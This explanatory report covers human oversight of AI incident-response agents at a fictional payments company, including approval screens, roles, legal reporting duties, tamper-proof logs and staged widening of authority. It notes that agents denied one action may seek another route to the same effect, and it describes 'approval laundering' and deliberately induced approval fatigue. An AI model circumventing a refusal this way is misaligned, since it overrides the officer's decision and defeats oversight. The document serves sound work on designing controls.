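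| Doctor's trust in the assistant | Error | Rate | Rate at other trust levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Accepting a wrong diagnosis | 26% | 8% |
| Low | Rejecting a correct diagnosis | 68% | 40% |

If the company counts only an officer's wrong approvals, it will reward her for refusing everything.

### Approval fatigue and lost practice

Approval fatigue means that reviewers check less carefully as they handle more requests. Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described becoming less careful over time, clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review when in a hurry. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) treats a reviewer's attention as a limited budget that each request draws on. In its illustration, a reviewer asked five times gives five careful answers, while one asked hundreds of times approves a malicious action along with the routine ones. These results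 come from a model that assumes fatigue, not from observing reviewers.

Reports of actual damage support the same conclusion. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt didn't show what the action would do. A prompt to run a setup script, for example, looks routine whatever the script contains. These reports leave out the occasions when nothing went wrong, so they can't be used to calculate an error rate.

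An attacker can deliberately cause approval fatigue. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes Google DeepMind's work on attacks that would wear reviewers down or show them harmless-looking summaries. At the payments company, an intruder might trigger 30 trivial approval requests before the one they want approved.

Loss of skill is slower. Ghanem cites Lisanne Bainbridge's four-decade-old argument that reliable automation leaves people with only the rare and difficult cases, and with less practice at handling them. An officer might face two real gateway decisions in a year. The argument is plausible, but Ghanem gives no data on how quickly incident responders lose their skills. He recommends scheduled practice without the AI, which would also let a company measure the decline.

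### Which remedies have evidence behind them

Experiments give some support to having officers form a view before they see the agent's recommendation, and to showing them contrary evidence. The evidence for limiting approval requests is mixed. Rotating staff, planting test cases and requiring two approvers are supported mainly by argument.

Yan (2026), in *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*, randomly assigned 240 trainee teachers to three groups and analysed results for 218. One group recorded a judgment before seeing the AI's advice, another saw the advice first, and a third worked without AI. When the advice was misleading, the odds of a correct answer were about 1.9 times as high for those who judged first. When the advice was sound, their odds were 0.82 times as high, with an interval from 0.60 to 1.13. That difference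 could be due to chance, but it's also possible that judging first made some people too stubborn to accept good advice.

The method doesn't work everywhere. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 participants in which three ways of forcing people to think first failed to reduce bias in psychiatric risk decisions. Some of the pathologists also abandoned correct estimates, even though they had recorded them before seeing the advice. For the gateway, the step seems worth its cost. At the earlier figures, a two-minute delay costs an expected $3,600, so the step is worthwhile if it raises the officer's catch rate by more than six percentage points.

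Contrary evidence seems to work best when shown selectively. When Srinivasan and Thomason showed reasons why the AI might be wrong only to people who reported high trust, acceptance of wrong advice fell by 10 to 23 per cent. Showing the reasons every time helped less, and in one setting people did worse than with no reasons. A ten-second pause before the final answer also reduced over-reliance among laypeople answering science questions. Srinivasan and Thomason couldn't reliably infer trust from behaviour, so the company can't target contrary evidence as precisely as they did. But it can show contrary evidence only at the gateway and leave it off routine requests.

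The evidence should also be quick to check. In *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces*, Rajhans (2026) had 12 security analysts and 12 students sort 16 alerts each. They were right 65 per cent of the time with only a confidence bar, 78 per cent when the screen showed what would change the AI's verdict, and 82 per cent with a confidence bar and an explanation they could open. The difference between the last two was not significant. Novices sometimes accepted fluent explanations uncritically. The test was small, had no group working without AI, and was run by an employee of Palo Alto Networks, but it supports showing the officer a fact that would change the decision rather than a persuasive paragraph.

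Limiting approval requests to save officers' attention works only if something else stops the bad actions. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants who had to approve actions individually let through 40.3 per cent of the overreaching actions they saw. In the initial sample of 94 people, rules that participants wrote in advance blocked 25 percentage points less overreach than individual approval did. The company can merge alerts about one login into a single request and drop requests about low-impact actions such as isolating a laptop, but it shouldn't reduce requests by having a tired officer write a broad permission.

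*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) proposes, but doesn't test, moving staff between tasks or between assisted and unassisted versions of the same task. Rotation is easy to try, but each new officer must know the gateway well enough to decide alone.

Indirect evidence supports planting test cases among the agent's requests. Ghanem cites research in which people monitoring a machine became less vigilant when it was reliably right and regained their vigilance when its reliability varied. Test cases also show whether the officer is checking requests. If one in ten of the agent's requests is unjustified and the officer approves 30 in a row, there is only about a 4 per cent chance that all 30 were justified. Approving a test request must not be able to disconnect the real gateway, and the company should stop sending test requests once a real incident begins.

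Two approvers can catch more mistakes, but they take longer to reach. Suppose each officer misses 40 per cent of false alarms, wrongly refuses 5 per cent of true ones and answers 85 per cent of calls in time. If they act independently, both will miss a false alarm only 16 per cent of the time. But at least one will refuse a true alarm about 10 per cent of the time, and both will answer in time for only 72 per cent of calls. If both read the same misleading summary, they may miss nearly as many false alarms as one officer would.

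Kang and colleagues require two approvals for high-impact actions on logins, customer-facing services or other organizations' policies, but they don't measure the effect of requiring the second approval. The payments company could require two approvals for cancelling every employee's credentials, one from the security supervisor and one from the owner of the login system. For the gateway, where a delay of minutes matters, it can keep one approving officer and have an engineer check the logs independently.

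### Operator, supervisor and accountable owner

Ghanem separates three roles that policies often combine as "human oversight":

- The operator performs or approves individual actions, and needs detailed knowledge of the task and enough time for each decision.
- The supervisor adjusts the agents' limits within policy, watches them work, can stop them, and audits a sample of their actions. This takes a view of the whole operation rather than deep knowledge of each case.
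- The accountable owner decides what the system is for and which actions may run without approval, accepts the remaining risk and answers for the outcome.

At the payments company, the officer is the operator for the gateway decision. The head of security operations could be the supervisor, and the chief operating officer could be the accountable owner.

One person can't do all three jobs at 02:20. While the officer reads the gateway's logs, she can't watch whether an agent is isolating harmless laptops elsewhere. If she could change the policy too, she might avoid a difficult approval by removing the requirement for it. She would also be auditing her own decisions. Ghanem wants the owner to be independent of the team that builds or operates the models, for much the same reason. In a small company, one person may act as operator one week and supervisor the next, as long as someone else audits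 her approvals.

### Disagreement, refusal and changed evidence

Suppose the officer has answered the call and wants to keep the gateway running, but her deputy joins and wants it disconnected. Her decision stands because she answered first and hasn't handed over authority. The deputy can add evidence and record an objection, and either of them can order a milder step from the written list, such as withholding the settlement file. If the company requires two approvals, one refusal blocks the action. The two then take the strongest of the milder steps that both accept, so that the intruder doesn't gain time while they argue.

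If the officer overrules the agent, her refusal has to cover the effect of the command as well as the command itself. *Let the Agent Do It?* points out that agents, by design, look for another route after someone denies a request. An agent that can't disconnect the gateway might disable the account the gateway runs under, which would also stop every payment. The program that enforces the agent's limits should therefore block any action that would stop payments. The agent may ask again only when a material fact has changed. Likewise, if she reconnects a laptop that the agent isolated, the agent shouldn't isolate it again on the same evidence.

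Evidence can change between approval and action. Suppose the officer approves disconnection at 02:45, and at 02:47 an engineer finds that the suspicious changes came from an authorized repair. The enforcing program should repeat the main evidence checks just before it acts, and return the request to the officer if a fact she relied on has changed. Only changes to facts listed in the request should send it back, because an intruder could otherwise delay the action indefinitely by making trivial changes. If the gateway has already been disconnected, the program should call her immediately so she can start the reconnection procedure.

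The action can also change after the officer approves it. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) cites research on "approval laundering", in which software executes something other than what the user approved. The officer's approval should specify the exact command, target and duration, and the program should reject anything else.

### Checking the officer's identity

At 02:50, a caller who sounds like the officer tells the gateway engineer to release the held route changes. SC Media warns that a familiar voice or face no longer proves identity, because attackers can synthesize both. Calling the officer back helps only if the engineer uses a trusted number from a source independent of the call. Two approvals add little protection if both come through a channel that one attacker can fake.

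An engineer who receives an order by phone should hang up and call the officer back on a number from a list kept outside the login service, since an intruder with an administrator's password might be able to edit the staff directory. The officer then confirms the order with a physical security key she registered beforehand. If she has lost the key, the decision passes to a deputy who has one. The engineer shouldn't make an exception for a caller who is senior or in a hurry, as an impostor would probably claim to be both.

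An intruder could also send the officer a false request, so she should open requests only in the company's approval application, never through a link in a message.

### A one-screen request to disconnect the gateway

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* observes that the information needed to judge an action may lie outside the action itself. Kang and colleagues want the officer's screen to show the affected systems, the uncertainty, the consequences, whether rollback is available and the options for overriding the agent. Their list can be applied to an invented case in which route changes continue despite a hold and a settlement is due at 04:00. A screen that shows only "Disconnect gateway: approve or refuse?" omits both the failed hold and the settlement.

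| Part of the screen | What the officer reads at 02:40 |
|---|---|
| Decision | Should the company disconnect the payment gateway? Answer by 02:55. |
| What happened | Someone changed six merchants' payment routes after the hold began. |
| Evidence | Gateway change log, which the engineer checked directly at 02:39. Open the log. |
| Confidence | 95% that an intruder made the changes. |
| Evidence against disconnecting | The changes have no effect until the 04:00 settlement file. The logs show no card data leaving. |
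| Not established | Why the hold failed. The gateway engineer expects to know by 02:50. |
| If you disconnect | No merchant can take card payments. Estimated cost: $150,000 an hour. Reconnecting takes five minutes, but the checks beforehand could take two days. |
| If you do nothing | The 04:00 file may send six merchants' money to the wrong accounts. |
| Choices | Disconnect; withhold the 04:00 file; suspend the six merchants; end all administrator sessions; do nothing. |
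| Your first view | Select one choice to reveal the agent's recommendation. |
| Agent's recommendation | Hidden until you select. |
| If nobody answers | At 02:55 a separate program withholds the file and keeps ringing. |
| Confirmation | Use your security key. Approval lasts five minutes and lapses if a fact listed here changes. |

An ordinary program should fill in the approval request's choices, costs and deadlines from the company's written entries. The agent supplies its claims, its confidence in them, and links to the original records. This limits how far a mistaken or compromised agent can shape the request. All five choices should be displayed at the same size, with none selected in advance.

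Suppose the officer chooses to withhold the file and then sees on the screen that the agent recommends disconnecting. She can ask which fact makes withholding the file insufficient. If the agent has none, her choice stands and the merchants keep selling. If the logs show at 02:48 that card data has started to leave, withholding the file no longer contains the intruder, and the program must ask her to decide again.

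## Responsibility, legal duties and records

Suppose the officer withholds the settlement file and the merchants' money arrives a day late. The agent supplied the findings, the officer made the decision, an engineer carried it out, and the chief operating officer had chosen months earlier who would handle such decisions. To determine responsibility, the company has to distinguish who performed an action, who authorized it, who set the policy behind it and who answers for the result.

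| | The agent isolates a laptop under its written entry | The officer has the gateway disconnected | The agent closes an alert about a real attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performed it | The agent | The gateway engineer | The agent |
| Authorized it | The head of security operations, who signed the entry | The officer | The head of security operations, who let the agent close that kind of alert |
| Set the policy | The chief operating officer | The chief operating officer | The chief operating officer |
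| Answers for the result | The chief operating officer | The officer for her judgment; the chief operating officer for the time and information she had | The chief operating officer |

The chief operating officer appears in both of the last rows because whoever accepts a risk in advance should explain it afterwards.

### One accountable person and the objection from control

The main argument for naming one person per decision is that people who share accountability can easily leave the work to each other. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum wrote in 1996 about the "problem of many hands", in which so many people contribute to a harm that each can blame the others. If security, operations and legal are jointly accountable for the gateway, each may assume that another has checked the agent's limits. A single accountable person has a reason to check those limits before an incident, and merchants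 and regulators know whom to ask afterwards.

One objection to holding a named officer responsible is that she may have had little control. Many philosophers hold that people deserve blame for an outcome only if they had enough control over it and could have known what they were doing. Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that learning machines create a "responsibility gap" because neither their makers nor their users can predict them well enough to meet those conditions. Naming an officer as responsible does not by itself give her more control.

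*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how a human operator can absorb the blame for a system that she could barely influence, which protects the reputation of the technology. The term comes from the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. A named officer may be blamed in the same way for the actions of an AI agent.

One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve stuck open and cooling water drained away, but the operators believed there was too much water and switched off the emergency pumps. No instrument showed the water level directly, so they inferred it from a tank that stayed full. Managers had also ignored earlier trouble with the filters that clogged and started the accident. Within two weeks, a front-page headline attributed the accident mainly to human error.

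In the other main case, ice blocked the speed sensors of Air France Flight 447 in 2009, and the autopilot handed control to the pilots. They stalled the aircraft, and it crashed about four minutes later, killing all 228 people on board. Elish points out that an autopilot meets its certification standard as long as it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. The autopilot had worked correctly by that standard, so the pilots were the only part of the system that could have failed. An agent that rings the officer at 02:20 could likewise meet its specification even if it gives her poor information.

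In the 1980s, software errors in the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, caused six massive overdoses, and public blame fell on the machine rather than its operators. The operators couldn't see the fault, and investigators had spent months on the causes before the press reported them. This suggests that the payments company shouldn't publicly name anyone's mistake until someone has reviewed the records.

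Elish chose her cases to illustrate the moral crumple zone, so we can't use them to estimate how often operators are blamed for failures they had little control over. She also writes about public blame rather than legal liability. An operator in a moral crumple zone can still be at fault. In 2018 a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian after its software misclassified her. Uber had disabled the car's built-in automatic braking, but the safety driver may also have been looking down. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

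Naming one officer is fair even where her control was limited, if the company separates explaining a decision from deserving blame for it and from paying for the harm. The officer always explains what she decided and why. She faces discipline only if she had the time, competence, evidence and means to decide well and failed to use them. The company compensates the merchants as its contracts and the law require, whether or not anyone was at fault, just as an employer often pays for an employee's mistake.

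Security chiefs raised a similar complaint in 2026. An opinion article in Infosecurity Magazine argues that companies hold them accountable for breaches while other people control the budgets and systems involved. It relies on a survey by Fastly, which sells security products. In the survey, 73 per cent of organizations called the security chief ultimately accountable for a breach, but IT operations staff helped manage incidents at 69 per cent of them. Ownership was considered clear by 43 per cent and unclear by the same share. The article doesn't give the sample size, and Fastly benefits from concern about the subject.

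The best-known legal cases only partly support the fear that a security chief will be punished for failing to stop an attack. A jury convicted Uber's former security chief, Joe Sullivan, in 2022 of obstructing a federal investigation and concealing a crime after a breach. In 2023 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) sued the software company SolarWinds and its security chief, largely over what the company had told investors about its security. Bloomberg Government's *Companies Weigh AI Cyber Risks in Disclosures to Atkins’ SEC* reports that the agency dropped the case in November 2025, after security executives and lawyers criticized it as overreach. Both cases were largely about disclosure, so an accurate record is more useful to a security chief than a vaguer job description.

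### Binding rules and guidance

The rules that apply depend on where a company operates and what it does. Suppose the payments company has an EU licence, belongs to a group with a UK bank, and has shares listed in the United States. The table shows the legal position in December 2026.

| Rule or document | Is it binding? | Effect on who decides |
|---|---|---|
| NIS2, the EU's cybersecurity directive | Yes, through each country's law | Management approves and oversees security measures |
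| DORA, the EU's regulation on digital resilience in finance | Yes, directly | Management bears ultimate responsibility and assigns roles |
| UK Senior Managers Regime | Yes, for firms within it | Named executives answer for defined areas |
| SEC disclosure rule, Item 1.05 | Yes, for most US-listed domestic companies | Someone must judge whether an incident is material to investors |
| GDPR, the EU's data protection regulation | Yes | The organization in charge of the data reports breaches |
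| EU AI Act, duties for high-risk systems | Yes, but not yet in application | Competent people must oversee high-risk systems |
| UK joint statement on frontier AI, May 2026 | No | Firms should consider automated defences |

NIS2 (European Union, 2022) requires the management bodies of essential and important organizations, in sectors such as energy and transport, to approve security measures, oversee them and take training. National law must make it possible to hold these bodies liable for infringements, which DLA Piper (2025) describes as personal accountability for management. Directors who never asked what the agent could do would find it hard to show that they oversaw it, though NIS2 doesn't make them liable for every mistaken isolation.

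Financial firms mostly follow DORA instead, because it takes precedence where the two overlap. The European Union allows them to use automated mechanisms to isolate affected systems during an attack, and requires network connections that staff can sever immediately. Firms must also record, test and approve changes to their systems, so an agent's patch needs the same controls as an engineer's. Management must set clear roles and approve the response plans. The board can leave the laptop entry to the head of security operations, but it should know which actions the agents may take without approval.

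DORA also requires all but the smallest firms to have an independent function that controls technology risk. Austria's financial regulator, the FMA, says in its guidance *DORA* that the security chief may hold that function if she is independent enough. A security chief who also runs the response agents would be checking her own work.

The UK regime gives senior managers at banks, insurers and many other financial firms written statements of responsibility. If a firm breaks a rule, the regulator can act against the manager responsible for that area, but it has to show that the manager failed to take reasonable steps to prevent the breach. In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority fined TSB Bank's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 for failing to take reasonable steps to manage a supplier before a 2018 computer migration that locked customers out of their accounts.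 The case concerned oversight before the failure, which suggests that the chief operating officer's preparation will matter more than whether she was awake at 02:10. Firms authorized only as payment institutions have generally been outside the regime, so in this example the regime would apply to the group's bank.

In May 2026 the FCA, the Bank of England and the Treasury issued a joint statement on frontier AI and cyber resilience. They want boards to understand the risks. They want firms to repair weaknesses faster, including through automation, while controlling the operational risks of doing so, and to consider AI-enabled defences that can act as fast as AI-driven attacks. The statement expressly adds no new expectations, so the company can't cite it as permission to let an agent disconnect the gateway.

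The AI Act requires human oversight of a response agent only if the agent counts as high-risk. An agent can count as high-risk if it is a safety component of critical infrastructure, such as a system that monitors water pressure. Recital 55, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, excludes components intended solely for cybersecurity. Most response agents should therefore not count as safety components, although the preamble only guides interpretation of the Act. An agent that also controls cooling in a data centre might not be excluded. The exclusion also doesn't cover the Act's separate high-risk category for systems that monitor and evaluate workers, which could include an agent that scores employees as insider threats.

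For high-risk systems, the supplier must make effective oversight possible and the user must assign it to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amending law had postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others. Until the duties apply, the payments company has to rely on its own tests of whether an officer's approval is effective.

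### Who declares an incident reportable

An agent can prepare a notification well before anyone is ready to send it. It can assemble the times, list the affected systems, link each statement to a record and calculate the possible deadlines. It shouldn't contact a regulator, because any false statement would be on record before anyone had read it. It also shouldn't state the number of affected customers as fact if the search for them is unfinished.

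The payments company can give the reporting decision to its head of compliance, with a lawyer as deputy. The officer and incident lead supply the facts, and the head of compliance decides whether those facts meet each law's test. This way, the officer who left the gateway running doesn't also decide whether the consequences were serious enough to report.

| Rule | What has to be reported | When the time starts | First deadline |
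|---|---|---|---|
| NIS2 | An incident that caused or could cause severe disruption, financial loss or considerable damage to others | When the organization becomes aware of the significant incident | 24 hours, then a fuller notification by 72 hours |
| DORA | A major incident | On classification as major, with an outer limit from awareness | Four hours after classification and no later than 24 hours after awareness |
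| GDPR | A personal data breach, unless it is unlikely to put people's rights at risk | When the organization in charge of the data becomes aware | 72 hours where feasible |
| SEC Item 1.05 | A cybersecurity incident that is material to investors | When the company decides that it is material | Four business days |

The DORA time limits come from a supplementary regulation, reprinted in Advisera's *Commission Delegated Regulation that supports DORA regulation*. In the regulation's preamble, the European Union explains that the short limit after classification gets information to supervisors quickly, while still allowing firms some time after they become aware of an incident. If the head of compliance classifies the incident as major at 08:30, the first report is due at 12:30. If she waits until 23:30, four hours would run to 03:30 the next morning, but the report is due when the outer limit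 expires, soon after 02:10.

A first report doesn't require a finished investigation. The NIS2 early warning mainly has to indicate, where applicable, whether the organization suspects a malicious act and whether the incident could affect other countries. Notification by itself doesn't increase the organization's liability under the directive. The GDPR lets an organization supply information in phases. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed extending the GDPR's reporting deadline from 72 to 96 hours and limiting reports to high-risk breaches. The company's lawyer should check whether these changes have taken effect before the company relies on them.

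Under the US rule, a company has four business days to disclose a cybersecurity incident after deciding that it is material. The SEC (2023) explained that the deadline doesn't run from discovery because a company often can't judge materiality on the same day. But the company must make that judgment without unreasonable delay. Jenner & Block's *SEC Adopts Rules on Cybersecurity Risk Management, Strategy, Governance and Incident Disclosure* reports that one of the agency's examples of unreasonable delay is a board committee deliberately postponing its meeting on materiality. If an intruder has taken a company's most valuable data, the company may be able to judge materiality before it has all the other facts.

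Gunderson Dettmer's *SEC Adopts Mandatory Cybersecurity Disclosure Framework for Public Companies* advises companies to settle in advance whether the board, a committee or certain officers will decide if an incident is material. At the payments company, the finance director and general counsel could decide together, because they know what investors already expect. An agent may estimate the losses but shouldn't decide materiality, which also depends on reputation, customers and possible lawsuits.

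This rule may change. freewritings.law reports that five banking and finance associations asked the SEC in April 2026 to rescind Item 1.05 or narrow it considerably. SIFMA's *Joint Trades Letter on Reforming Regulation S-K* (2026) asks for parallel changes for foreign companies, which use a different form to disclose material incidents. *Cybersecurity Incidents* records that River Financial Corp filed under Item 1.05 on 25 June 2026 and amended the filing three times. In November, A&O Shearman's *The SEC’s Public Company Agenda* (2026) described a line-by-line review of the wider disclosure rules, with some final rules due in early 2027.

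### When the clock starts if an agent knew first

NIS2, DORA and the GDPR refer to an organization becoming aware, but do not explain how that applies to an AI agent's finding. Under guidance from the European data protection authorities, an organization is aware of a breach once it has a reasonable degree of certainty that a security incident has compromised personal data. The guidance allows a short investigation first. An unverified alert from software or a person would therefore seldom be enough to make the organization aware.

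The deadline is harder to determine when an agent has recorded good evidence of a breach but no person has read it. Suppose the agent records at 18:00 on Friday that a stranger has downloaded a table of cardholders' names, and nobody opens the finding until 09:00 on Monday. The company then has nine hours left if the 72 hours began when the agent recorded the finding, or until 09:00 on Thursday if they began when someone read it.

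The company should count the reporting period from the moment the agent's records first met the company's written criteria for a reportable incident, even if a lawyer might defend a later time. The company could argue that software can't be aware of anything and that its agents are often wrong. A regulator could reply that the company chose the agent to detect breaches, and that it would otherwise gain time by leaving findings unread. The regulator's argument seems stronger if the evidence was complete on Friday.

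This is a cautious internal rule and doesn't settle what the law requires. For the rule to work, an ordinary program should check the criteria, start the timer and call the head of compliance or her deputy. The agent shouldn't be able to stop the timer by changing its assessment. If the head of compliance finds that the alert was false, she closes the matter and records why.

### SecODD's accountability record

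Laws assign duties to organizations and managers, but an incident may also involve the agent's supplier, an outside monitoring company and a cloud provider. Kang and colleagues, whose framework is also the source of the operating envelope, propose recording a role, authority, duty and evidence for each party. The entries below adapt their scheme to the payments company.

| Role | Authority | Duty | Evidence |
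|---|---|---|---|
| Payments company | Suspend the agent or reduce its autonomy | Write the envelope, approve high-impact actions, rehearse overrides and rollbacks | Versions of the envelope, approval logs, drill records |
| Agent's supplier | Send safety updates and withdraw unsafe playbooks | Test the agent within its envelope and disclose known limits | Model versions, test reports, update records |
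| Outside monitoring company | Escalate alerts and hold actions that await approval | Watch the systems as agreed and preserve records | Escalation log, service reports |

After an incident, a reviewer identifies which safeguard failed and who could have prevented or detected the failure. In the false ransomware alarm, Kang and colleagues hold the company responsible for the missing link to the change schedule, the supplier for the agent's sensitivity to changes in its data, and the infrastructure provider for the delivery of logs. But the same audit rates the logs as complete, so it is unclear why the infrastructure provider shares responsibility. Before dividing responsibility, a real review would need evidence of what each party did.

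Their test of due care, meaning reasonable precautions, has seven conditions:

1. The organization has declared a versioned operating envelope and a list of forbidden actions.
2. People have authorized high-impact actions in advance and can review them within a set time.
3. Independent testers have attacked the agent and watched it work without letting it act.
4. The logs would reveal tampering and cover inputs, versions, scores, commands and overrides.
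5. The organization installs safety-critical updates by the supplier's deadline.
6. Staff regularly rehearse rollbacks and overrides through several channels.
7. The organization reports incidents to the competent registry after 24 hours, 72 hours and 30 days.

Agents with high-impact authority must meet all seven conditions, but agents that only advise don't need to meet them. Kang and colleagues call the set a "safe harbor" but say it gives no automatic legal immunity. A company could meet the seventh condition and still break DORA's four-hour limit.

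They also propose a score for how strongly an action points to the organization that deployed the agent:

score = *α* × *O* + *β* × (1 − *P*) + *γ* × *G*

*O* is 1 if the action was outside the envelope and 0 otherwise. *P* is the intervention probability, which the company estimates from its test calls. *G* is 1 if a due-care condition materially failed and 0 otherwise. The organization or its regulator chooses the weights *α*, *β* and *γ*.

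Suppose all three weights are 1. The agent isolates a laptop within its envelope, the chance of a timely override at night is 70 per cent, and every due-care condition holds. The score is 0 + 0.3 + 0, or 0.3. In the mass lockout caused by a clock error, the agent acted outside its envelope and nobody could intervene in time, so the score is at least 2. When an officer can't be reached, the formula counts this against the organization rather than her, which gives her some protection from becoming a moral crumple zone.

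The score doesn't measure damages, as Kang and colleagues make clear. Wrongly isolating one laptop and wrongly stopping every merchant's sales can get the same score. A company can also lower its score by writing a wider envelope, even if the wider envelope was the mistake. The second and third terms can overlap, because poor override arrangements may lower *P* and also fail a due-care condition. Kang and colleagues haven't calibrated the weights on real incidents. The company can use the three terms as headings for a review, but shouldn't use their sum to set a fine or decide who loses a job.

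### A decision log for the 02:10 incident

The log below follows the version of the incident in which the company contains the intruder and keeps the gateway running. The administrator has confirmed by phone that she wasn't working. All version names and details are invented.

| Time | Decision or event | Who acted, and on what authority | Evidence available then | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 02:10 | Alert opened | Login service, automatically | Administrator's login from a laptop new to the account | Agent began investigating |
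| 02:11 | Isolate the laptop | Agent, under laptop entry 4, signed by the head of security operations | Login record, live laptop signal, no isolations yet that hour | Checking program confirmed isolation |
| 02:12 | Hold route changes and end the session | Agent, under gateway entry 2, signed by the head of security operations | Session could change routes; calendar showed no approved work | Hold active until 08:12; session ended |
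| 02:24 | Keep the gateway connected | Officer, under shutdown policy 7 | Agent's four findings; head of payments said routes take effect at 04:00 | Payments continued |
| 02:25 | Disable the administrator's account | Officer approved with her security key; response program sent the command | Administrator denied using the account | Failed; login service didn't respond |
| 02:29 | Repeat the command | Engineer on duty, under the 02:25 approval | Login service responding again | Engineer confirmed the account disabled |
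| 03:20 | Postpone the patch and restrict the administration page | Officer decided; engineer carried it out | Patch passed its tests, but no engineer had read it | Page limited to two supervised machines |
| 03:50 | Release the settlement file | Head of payments | Gateway engineer found no unauthorized route changes | File left at 04:00 |
| 07:12 | Renew the hold | Officer, under gateway entry 2 | Search for the intruder's access unfinished | Hold extended to 14:12 |
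| 08:30 | Classify the incident as major | Head of compliance, under reporting policy 3 | Intruder reached a critical service; timer counted from 02:12 | First report due at 12:30; sent at 11:05 |

A reviewer who wants to know why the company didn't disconnect the gateway can open the 02:24 record. It should contain the screen the officer saw, her first choice, the agent's recommendation and her reason. If investigators discover a week later that the intruder had copied card data at 02:05, the reviewer can check whether any evidence of this had reached the officer by 02:24. If none had, the failure lies in detection or in what the agent passed on, and it would be unfair to judge her by the later discovery.

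The 02:25 and 02:29 rows show that the account remained usable for four minutes after the officer approved disabling it. The log also has to include decisions not to act. If the agent had closed the alert at 02:11, the reviewer would need to see the searches that led to that decision and the rule that allowed it.

Each row should link to more detailed records. Kang and colleagues recommend recording the alert, the model and policy versions, the confidence scores, the actions considered, the commands executed and any human override. Legal 500's *Responding To AI-Driven Cyber Incidents* (2026) recommends preserving prompts, records of tool use and messages between agents as well. The records should also include the agent's explanation, but the reviewer should rely more on the inputs and commands because a model's stated reasons may not match what produced its choice.

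The agent must not be able to rewrite the log. Kang and colleagues suggest a one-way channel, which lets records enter a store but gives the agent no way to change them. A hash chain adds a digital fingerprint of each record to the next, so anyone who alters an earlier record breaks the match. Neither method ensures that a record was accurate when it was written.

A log can also pass a completeness check without the most important records. Under Kang and colleagues' test, an organization passes if at least 95 per cent of the required evidence is available. If the incident requires 40 records, 38 are enough, even when the two missing ones are the officer's approval and the command that followed. The company should make those two records compulsory for every high-impact action and block the action if the program can't save them. Isolating a laptop can still go ahead with a temporary local record,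 because otherwise a failed log server would leave the intruder connected.

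## Testing, widening and withdrawing authority

Before the head of security operations signs the laptop entry, the company needs some evidence that the agent will isolate the right machines. *SENTINEL-RL* (2026), which describes a security agent and its safeguards, reports that security chiefs consistently raise five concerns before authorizing any agent: the consequences of false alarms, whether staff can reverse its actions, how to test containment safely, how to satisfy auditors, and when a person must step in. A benchmark score addresses few of these concerns, so the company has to gather its own evidence, which it can do in steps that each put slightly more at risk.

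### Four steps to independent action

| Step | What the agent does | Evidence required before the next step | Who signs the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay | Decides past incidents from stored records | It does at least as well as staff did and never chooses a machine that the entry excludes | Head of security operations |
| Shadow mode | Decides live alerts but can't act | A run of correct decisions long enough for the cost of a mistake, and a check of alerts it would have closed | Head of security operations, and the head of payments for the gateway |
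| Action with approval | Acts once an engineer or officer agrees | Staff can reverse the action on real machines, and approvers catch planted errors | The same people, and the chief operating officer, who accepts the remaining risk |
| Limited independent action | Acts alone within the written entry | A steady record over several months before anyone raises a limit | The same people as for the previous step |

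Replaying past incidents takes little effort, but Zhao and colleagues warn that the records contain hindsight. A ticket titled "stolen password" reveals the answer, so engineers should remove everything written after the alert. The archive also consists mostly of attacks that somebody detected. If the agent asks which programs were running on a laptop and nobody saved the list, replay can't supply it. A poor result is enough to reject an agent, but a good one only justifies moving it to shadow mode.

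*Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) defines shadow mode as running the agent on real inputs while the system blocks any effect on the outside world. The company should enforce the block through the agent's permissions. Analysts should decide before they see the agent's decision, because it could influence them, and their agreement would then be poor evidence that the agent was right. A reviewer then has to establish what happened, since the agent and the analyst may both have dismissed a real attack. Shadow mode also can't show how the agent behaves after its actions change the situation, for example when a laptop it has isolated stops sending logs.

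Zhao and colleagues want a review before each increase in an agent's authority. It would establish which records support the agent's claims, which tools it can call and which of those tools can make changes. It would also cover how the agent expresses doubt, what confirms recovery or triggers a rollback, and which kind of test supports the authority requested. Ghanem wants the company to record who widened the agent's authority each time. US government cloud security offers a precedent in a control, reproduced by ATO Pathways, that requires a senior official to authorize a system before it starts operating and to update that authorization at a set frequency.

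### What a clean record proves

Suppose the agent makes a wrong decision with probability *π*, and its decisions are independent. The chance of *n* correct decisions in a row is (1 − *π*)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper limit is the error rate at which a run that clean would happen only 5 per cent of the time:

(1 − *π*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *π* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or about 3/*n*

*Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* derives the exact version for small medical trials, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes using 3/*n* for side effects that never appeared in a drug's trials. The approximation works well when there are more than about 30 decisions. The table uses the exact formula and assumes the company sees 100 suspicious laptops a quarter and considers a gateway shutdown once a year.

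| Correct decisions in a row | Upper limit on the error rate | Time needed for laptops | Time needed for gateway shutdowns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 63% | 3 days | 3 years |
| 10 | 26% | 9 days | 10 years |
| 30 | 9.5% | 4 weeks | 30 years |
| 59 | 5% | 8 weeks | 59 years |
| 300 | 1% | 9 months | 300 years |

After 300 correct isolations, the company can expect at most about four wrong ones among the next year's 400, at a total cost of $2,000. That easily justifies letting the agent isolate laptops alone. The company needn't wait nine months to allow this, because isolating at once is worthwhile on cost even if nearly 99 per cent of alerts are false. A longer record would still help the company find harms that the $500 estimate leaves out, such as isolating the laptop of someone who is running the response.

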